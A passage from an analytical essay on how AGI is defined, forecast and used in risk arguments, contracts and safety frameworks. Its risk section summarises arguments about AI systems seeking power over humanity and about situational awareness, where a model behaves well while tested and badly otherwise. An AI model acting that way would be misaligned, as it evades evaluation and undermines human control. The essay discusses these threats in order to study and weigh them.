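Long before Astra, others had said that AGI already existed. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay in *Noema* magazine called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Musser explains that they based this claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. Earlier AI systems could do only what their developers had built them to do.

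Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models had many flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, which was finished in 1945 and is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, and its operators had to rewire it for each new problem, but it was as general as the computers that replaced it.

The comparison with ENIAC works well for breadth but less well for level of performance. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can, but extra time would probably not have enabled GPT-4 to do what the models of 2026 can do. The essay therefore gives a good reason to call the models of 2023 general, but it doesn't show that they were good enough at most tasks to meet a definition that also sets a level. Google DeepMind also treated ChatGPT as general, classing it as "Emerging AGI" in a grid published a month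 later.

### The argument from how we judge people

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI is generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Chen and Danks are philosophers, Belkin is a computer scientist and Bergen is a linguist. Daily Nous quotes enough of the comment to reconstruct its main argument:

1. There is no exact threshold for general intelligence, but there are clear cases. People have it, and pocket calculators don't.
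2. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer their intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of machines.
4. Language models pass the Turing test and perform as well as experts in some fields, which is more than we ask of a person.
5. So they are generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues answer several objections similarly. They point out that models confidently state falsehoods, but so do people when they have false memories. Critics also say that models have no internal picture of the world, but Chen and colleagues say that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

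Tim Maudlin objected to the third step. In a grocery shop, he wrote, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a fruit that grew on a plant. But if you learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough, and it would not be biased to check more carefully. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so behaviour that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be weaker evidence in a machine.

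Maudlin is right about the method, and the unevenness of AI abilities is another reason to accept his point. Another commenter at Daily Nous made the related point that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions lie outside her expertise, and her mistakes will probably be about those, whereas it is hard to predict where a model will go wrong.

This weakens step 3 but doesn't refute the conclusion. Evaluators can test a model's abilities one by one instead of inferring them from a conversation, and by December 2026 they had tested far more of them than when the comment appeared. But when asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him that a system was intelligent, Maudlin said that results alone could not.

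### Creativity and efficient learning

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. As an objection to calling Astra an AGI, the first remark sets a very high bar, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher and a machine could match an ordinary person at everything without doing anything Goertzel couldn't.

His remark about creativity is harder to assess. Willison (2026) described in August how OpenAI had set an internal version of Astra to work on mathematical problems whose main results had not advanced for at least ten years. OpenAI published ten solutions, each costing less than $2,000. Solving such problems takes new ideas, so it is hard to maintain that these models never produce any. But people had chosen the problems, and Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many others it had tried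 without success.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that models have to take in the entire internet and use vast computing power to answer simple questions. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. People fail this standard by definition, so it describes a superintelligence. A fairer standard would require only that a system learn about as efficiently as people do.

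Chen and colleagues reply that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one. That is true of chess, but if the rules changed, the faster learner would probably adapt first. Efficient learning therefore matters to general intelligence because tasks change, and the relevant measure is how fast a trained model learns something new. Astra needed fewer moves than most people to master the games in ARC-AGI-3. The amount of text it read during training is a weaker objection, just as people don't think less of a doctor's judgement because she spent a long time at medical school.

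### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

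The tasks exclude physical work. Ten separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide.

| Tasks | Human standard | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | Undecided. Models can attempt all three, but the bet requires reliability |
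| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | Partly shown by ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and turn-based |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Undecided, for the same reason as obituaries |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Experts | Not shown. Astra failed about two in five tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
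| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | The very best | Undecided, and partly a matter of taste |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | The very best | Arguably done in mathematics. Judges would have to decide whether that counts as science |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Probably within reach. The agreed test is 20 papers out of 20 |

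Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI and then judged Astra by these tasks instead. But Marcus and Brundage had published the tasks nine months before that definition appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra.

Forrester's other criticism, that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence, is correct. Six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system has to succeed at two or more of the hardest four to reach eight, which hardly any human could do. Succeeding at eight tasks is therefore a reasonable sufficient condition for AGI but a bad necessary one. A system with no literary talent could meet it through mathematics, such as by settling famous conjectures, if it also managed all six of the easier tasks. The bet might then depend on one of those easier tasks, such as writing an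 obituary without making anything up.

### How the best models do by each definition

In December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Much of the evidence below comes from the September version of Astra, and the newer models probably do at least as well.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
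| Breadth alone | One model can write, program, operate a computer and prove theorems | Met since about 2023 | Nothing, but the criterion sets no level |
| Maruyama's eight attributes | Logic, and a good understanding of moral and emotional questions | Not met | Goals of its own, self-repair, and a body that it keeps alive |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can calculate the score exactly | No verdict | A pass mark and an agreed programming language |
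| Learning as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than most people in ARC-AGI-3 | Met for small games | Evidence from longer and messier tasks |
| Median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Very strong in mathematics, and strong in programming | Plausible but not shown | Human comparisons in learning, self-knowledge and social skill |
| Well-educated adult in all ten domains | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Not shown | A new score, especially for long-term memory |
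| OpenAI's charter | Astra's results on tests of office and computer work | Not met if physical work counts, otherwise not shown | Reliability across most paid work, and robots |
| Economic Turing Test for half of all jobs, by pay | No trial on that scale | Untested | Employers who hire without knowing what they are hiring |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the bet | Strongest in discovery and formal proof | Undecided | A ruling by the judges |

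Only the criterion that requires breadth alone is clearly met. The verdict on the median skilled adult is the least certain, because it depends on what "most" means. The best models could reasonably be said to have passed if it means 60% of the cognitive tasks that people do at a desk, but not if it means 95%. The lack of a new score for the ten domains is easier to fix, because evaluators could run those tests on a current model.

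### Facts and words

David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is only about a word by forbidding the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Google DeepMind's researchers would have had little to disagree about in 2023, since they agreed that language models could attempt a wide range of tasks and were often bad at them. Bach and Agüera y Arcas agree that models learn from an enormous amount of text, and differ mainly over whether this should count against the models.

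On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A model could meet somebody's definition of AGI and also be hard to monitor, so Pachocki and Huang need not disagree about what Astra can do, although The Next Web presented their views as opposites. They seem to disagree about how fast to build Astra's successors.

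Other disputes would remain even if people stopped using the term "AGI". Walsh's bet is about facts, and people could try to settle it by comparing Astra with an eight-year-old. Whether models can come up with good research ideas that nobody asked for is also a factual question, and evaluators could test it by letting a model choose its own problems. Maudlin and Chen and colleagues disagree about what can be inferred about intelligence from behaviour, so more test results would not resolve their dispute.

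Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance what would count as strong evidence of AGI, so they could disagree about what machines will be able to do by the end of 2027 rather than about what the word means. The judges will still have to interpret some criteria, such as what makes an obituary engaging.

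## How much do forecast dates depend on the definition?

A change of definition can move a forecast by decades, even when the two definitions look almost the same. The clearest example is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). Some of the researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), defined as "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each whole job without help, better and more cheaply than people.

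The averaged forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2116. The two earlier surveys in the series had a similar gap.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL could arrive while every surgeon and lorry driver still had a job. The later date for FAOL therefore doesn't reflect the time employers take to replace people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is mistaken when it says that FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment".

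Sarma and colleagues also misdefine HLMI at one point as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. If Grace's respondents had been forecasting that, the gap would be easy to understand, because doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

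### Why is the gap a puzzle?

Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires, they can do everything a surgeon or plumber does. That includes coordinating the work, since running a ward or a building site is also a task. HLMI therefore seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL), so the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI.

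Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a war that closed the laboratories. The people forecasting FAOL, unlike the HLMI group, first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher would become automatable, and named a job that they thought would be among the last.

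Fear of disruption can explain little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024), respondents on average gave HLMI a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance. If HLMI would bring FAOL with it, disruption could account for that difference only if respondents saw a roughly 65% chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years, and few AI researchers can have thought it that likely.

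In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have misread the questions in two ways. They may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last to become automatable count against this. Computer and mathematical jobs were named most often (91 answers), followed by scientists (77). If respondents had been thinking mainly of physical work, they would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumber. Respondents may also have forecast the adoption of AI despite the instruction not to. In that case, RAND's description would fit some people's answers, though not the question they were asked. The published results can't settle this, because nobody asked respondents what they had in mind.

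The most promising explanation seems to be that respondents give later dates after considering particular jobs. "Every task" may bring a typical task to mind, whereas someone who has just named the hardest job to automate has to estimate when that job will be automated. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, could easily test this by asking the same questions about jobs before the question about HLMI.

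That would not make the later date more accurate. Mathematics and programming, which respondents named most often as the last to be automated, are among the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest. Respondents' estimates of progress in their own areas of AI also fit the earlier date better. Grace and colleagues asked how far those areas had come towards human level since respondents began working in them. At that pace, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

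The wording of a question can change forecasts a lot even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a set probability, and half estimated its probability by a set year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combines them, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that so far it has nearly always been the earlier one. Of seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He is right about the selective reporting, but the combined date hides the most interesting result, that the researchers' answers conflict. Reporting both dates, with the questions, is better.

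### The arithmetic of lists

A definition that requires several things at once will usually produce a later date than a definition that requires any one of them. Suppose that each of Maruyama's eight attributes has a 90% chance of being met by a certain year. If the attributes are independent, meaning that progress on one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that a system has all eight is

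0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

or 43%. If they all arrive together, because a single advance brings the whole set, the chance is 90%. It can also be lower than 43%. In the worst case, exactly one attribute is missing whenever the system falls short. The eight separate 10% chances of failure then add up to 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of success.

Two forecasters can agree about how soon each attribute is likely to be achieved and still give different dates for AGI, because their definitions require different attributes. If both give each of eight attributes a 50% chance by 2030 and a 92% chance by 2042, a forecaster who requires only one particular attribute would give AGI a 50% chance by 2030. One who requires all eight, and thinks they are independent, would not reach 50% until about 2042, since 0.92^8 is about 51%.

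Real attributes are rarely independent. A better way of learning from few examples would probably improve reasoning, memory and social understanding together, so a system with all three would arrive not much later than the slowest of them. Maruyama's list is different because some of its items depend on what developers want. A company that gets better at controlling its models may also get better at keeping them from forming their own goals, so progress towards a safe product could make a system that meets the full list less likely.

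Definitions also affect whether forecasts can be scored. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on scoring AGI forecasts, looks at the annual *State of AI Report* by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each report grades the previous year's predictions, and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Of the previous ten predictions, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. The October 2026 report made nine more, ending with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that this one has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could grade it in a year.

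### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, avoids that problem by publishing exact criteria. It has one question about "weakly general" AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and a harder one about "general" AI. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
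|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on sentences in which one must work out what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on exam questions in many subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Technical skill | Better than 75% of students on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten past exams in its training data | 90% of programming problems at job-interview level, at the first attempt |
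| Practical test | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, using robotic hands or the like |
| Who could pass | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Estimate in October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Estimate at one point in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

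Neither question had resolved by early December 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* then showed an estimate of 15 April 2030, about three years earlier than its estimate in October 2025. The estimate for weakly general AI moved only about six weeks between the two copies in the table, though AI improved greatly in that time.

The criteria probably explain why the easier question has been so slow to resolve. A model trained on a large part of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten past SAT exams, and companies have little to gain by training one without them. There is also little demand for an AI that has played a 1980s game for under 100 hours, so the question could stay open for years after people lose interest in its subject.

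Sarma and colleagues argue that exact criteria tend to make forecasts earlier, because checkable criteria are narrower than the idea of AGI and so easier to meet. This is plausible for the general question, but the weakly general question shows that narrow criteria can also make the date later. A system may be far more capable than the question's author had in mind and still fail one outdated item.

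The answers to a third question show how much the practical test matters. In the 2026 copy, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. The calculation is rough because medians do not add exactly and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question. But the order makes sense if a superintelligence can be pure software, since the definition of general AI requires assembling a toy car.

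#### What happens when a question resolves

If a company connected a good language model to a robot trained on model kits, and the combination passed all four tests for general AI, Metaculus would resolve the question that day. None of the tests lasts a month, so the same system might still be unable to keep a small shop's accounts for that long. A system that could do every desk job but could not control a robot would leave the question open. People could therefore still disagree about whether a system that passed the four tests was an AGI.

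Some forecasters expect this. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put a 76% chance on the general question resolving because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence, but the market is a useful way to ask about a definition and its test separately.

Fixed criteria are still useful because they make it possible to check at least some forecasts. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about well-specified milestones deserves less trust about vague ones.

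### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even people who agree about what a machine must be able to do may have different events in mind when they give a date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

1. **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Deployment:** the ability has become part of widely used products or ways of working.
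3. **Transformation:** it has begun to affect productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may spread faster, since a company can release software to the whole world in a day, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. But a hospital that gets access to an excellent diagnostic model overnight still has to change its procedures and insurance, and the law may have to change too.

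A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 can therefore both be right. The computer scientist is forecasting the first stage and the economist the third.

HLMI and FAOL both belong to the first stage, so this distinction does not explain the 69-year gap unless respondents misread the question. The distinction does apply to "transformative AI", which the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A model that could bring about such a change would not yet be transformative if its owner kept it from being used.

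Which stage matters depends on the decision. Someone planning retraining for office workers can watch the second and third stages and will have some warning, but anyone worried that an AI could help with cyberattacks has to watch the first, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used.

### Where estimates stood in late 2026

The 2023 survey is now old. Its respondents expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came three years later. In July 2025, Katja Grace told AlexChalk, who had asked a question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025), that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. But in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the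 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

Smaller and newer groups have used other definitions. Lee reports a spring 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes experts and people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median answer was 2050.

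The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, ran an open survey that redefined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's median forecast was 2030.

The project's staff forecast a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought AI would probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

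| Milestone | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers replaceable | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Four tests, including a model car | Metaculus, December 2026 | 2030 |
| Every cognitive task | AI Futures Project, survey of 2025 | 2030 |
| 90% of non-physical work, at expert level | LEAP, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Every task (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 |
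| Every occupation (FAOL) | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2116 |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. AI could replace AI researchers while being useless at nursing, so the first and last dates are not forecasts of the same event. Other people also revised their dates in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is a higher bar than any in the table.

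But the definitions can't easily explain why the AI Futures Project's open survey gives 2030 for all cognitive tasks while LEAP gives 2050 for 90% of non-physical work. LEAP sets a demanding standard of quality, but it allows AI to fail a tenth of the work. The gap more likely comes from who answered. The open survey attracts people who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it, while LEAP chose its members.

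LEAP's members have tended to be too cautious in forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the top score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern more widely. Over the previous 18 months, forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect LEAP's definition to be met before 2050, though it doesn't show how much earlier.

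### Disagreement about the same milestone

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters who share a definition can still give different dates. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the same definition to forecast when AI could take over the coding at an AI company. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030.

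The spread among survey respondents is much larger. Of those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about one in seven said 4% or less, and about one in seven said 75% or more. For FAOL, Adamczewski found that many respondents thought it almost impossible by 2100, while many others thought it almost certain. The 2116 date is an average of these two groups' forecasts and doesn't represent either group's view very well.

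Sarma and colleagues name three questions behind such disagreements. The first is whether current methods will produce AGI if companies keep adding computing power, or whether AGI will require a new idea, for example about lasting memory. The second is how fast abilities will improve once AI does much of the research on AI. Someone who expects this to make research ten times faster will give early dates, close together, for almost any definition. If they instead think that experiments and computer chips will limit the speedup, their dates will be spread over decades. The third question is how quickly businesses and governments will adopt AI, which affects dates for deployment and transformation much more than dates for capability.

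Better evidence about benchmarks may not bring forecast dates closer together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about how much a high score would change the world outside the test. Lifland, for instance, expected AGI within years, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had argued that it was several decades away.

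Forecast dates also depend on the method of asking. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria exactly but at one point showed an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus arises because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date pulls upwards, while Metaculus's is a median. Manifold's market also has far fewer participants, with 23 traders.

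Experts can disagree widely even about an unusually clear milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. They could hardly have disagreed about what the problems were, since mathematicians had stated them precisely in 2000. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 supports the higher estimates, although one could argue that a mathematician who guided the work should share the credit with the AI.

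## Why do definitions matter for claims about risk, and for contracts and laws?

Many people want to know when AGI will arrive because they fear what it might do. But the main arguments for catastrophe rest on particular properties of a machine, such as having goals or being able to do AI research, and would be just as strong without the word "AGI". The effects of a contract or law, however, can depend on a single word, as they did in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

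### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how likely AI is to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
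- **Agentic planning:** they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models are accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Properties it needs | Estimate |
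|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | All three | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Advanced capability and planning, which make them useful | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | Objectives, planning and strategic awareness | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | The same | 65% |
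| 5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Mainly advanced capability | 40% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | None, since this is about what the future would be worth | 95% |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

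None of the premises requires breadth. A system that was brilliant at hacking, persuasion and strategy could satisfy all of them even if it couldn't write a poem or teach a child to read. It also wouldn't need emotions, a body or goals it had chosen itself. An objective supplied by its developers would be enough, because power is useful for achieving almost any objective. But if a machine had no objectives, premises 3 and 4 would fail, and the total would drop to nearly zero however intelligent the machine was.

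A system can also be an AGI without having the properties that worry Carlsmith. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could excel in many fields, and so meet an economic definition, without pursuing goals autonomously. Breadth still matters indirectly, because a system that can do most tasks is more likely to be good at the few that bring power, and more people will want to use it.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related property, situational awareness, in its version of the argument. A system with this property knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, so it could behave well while its developers are testing it and badly otherwise. Evaluators can look for situational awareness without first deciding whether the system is an AGI.

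Another argument about risk depends mostly on a single ability, which is doing AI research. If AI could do nearly all of the research needed to make better AI, each generation might produce the next much faster than people could, leaving little time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. A system that could do only this research would be narrow by most definitions.

### Settling a question of risk by wording

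Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first machine with human breadth will turn against its makers. If AGI means a machine with human breadth, there is a 20% chance that the first AGI will do so. If the definition also requires good behaviour, the chance is zero, because a machine that turned against its makers would not count as an AGI, even though it would be just as dangerous.

A definition can also exaggerate the danger. If it requires self-preservation, then an AGI will by definition resist being switched off, but we learn little from this about the machines developers will actually build.

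If a definition of AGI requires autonomy, the oracle that only answers questions isn't an AGI. Carlsmith's argument doesn't apply to it either if it has no objectives. But a person who wanted to start an epidemic could still ask it how to grow a pathogen. The company that sold the oracle could truthfully say that it had not built AGI, even if the oracle's answers had helped cause an epidemic.

### Aguirre's three properties and Bengio's scientist

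Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, designed a definition of AGI around whether people can control a system. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has high intelligence but neither of the other two. A chatbot that only answers questions can have generality and intelligence without much autonomy. Aguirre thinks that people can usually control systems with one or two of these properties, but that a machine with all three could replace people and escape their control.

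He wants governments to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them. They would do this mainly by capping computing power at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run it. Below the cap, safety rules would get stricter as a system combined more of the three properties. Developers would also face the heaviest legal liability for systems that had all three, which would give them a reason to build more limited tools instead.

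This policy handles the oracle better than the definition alone would, because a system with two of the properties still faces some rules. Its weakness is that autonomy is much easier to add than the other two properties. A simple program that keeps prompting a capable chatbot can turn the chatbot into an agent.

The cap on computing power would still apply to such an agent, but computing power is a crude measure. Sarma and colleagues observe that governments can monitor it more easily than ability, but the same amount can produce quite different abilities. Developers might also design their models to stay just under the limit.

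Yoshua Bengio proposes building a machine that is highly intelligent but has no goals of its own. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues called it "Scientist AI" because its job would be to understand the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so if the evidence supported two theories, the system would give weight to each rather than confidently choose one.

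A Scientist AI could help with research and act as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, such as deleting a company's records, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the probability was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop the idea.

Under Aguirre's definition, a Scientist AI would not be an AGI, however intelligent it was, because it would lack autonomy. But it might be one under the ten-domain definition that Bengio himself helped write, which does not mention goals. The label makes no difference to Carlsmith's argument, which depends on a machine having objectives that can go wrong, because a Scientist AI would have no objectives.

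The proposal has two difficulties. Nobody yet knows whether developers can train a machine to be that capable without it acquiring goals. As with any oracle, people could also use a Scientist AI's answers to do harm or build an agent around it, so keeping it safe would mean controlling who could use it and what they connected it to.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid defining AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that require stronger precautions when a model gains a specific dangerous ability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework has also included the ability to do AI research autonomously as a threshold.

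The frameworks take this approach because a system could be dangerous well before it was generally intelligent. Sarma and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that this may happen under any definition of AGI. Under a definition that requires only breadth, AGI arrived in about 2023, before models had most of the abilities that these frameworks are meant to catch.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance from a person. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the threshold, it slowed the release for more safety testing. The Next Web (2026) reported that the versions for business users and paying subscribers blocked the most advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI had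 reserved for a small group of trusted testers.

The cybersecurity rating affected who could use Astra and for what, while Greg Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" affected neither. A hospital worried about hackers would also learn far more from the rating than from the remark.

However, a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. A model might stay below every threshold and still do great harm by combining moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and planning. Companies also write the thresholds for their own models. And laboratory tests may miss some of the abilities that matter most, such as disrupting a real power grid, because these are hard to test safely.

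### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause would have stopped one company from owning a share of something that OpenAI had promised would benefit everybody.

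The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Because that wording leaves open whether "most" is measured in jobs, hours or money, the rights to a model might have depended on which measure a court chose.

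According to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by the news site Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but in 2019 the company was too far behind in AI to refuse it. The same sources said that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent could be too narrow to count as AGI under most definitions.

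#### The profit criterion

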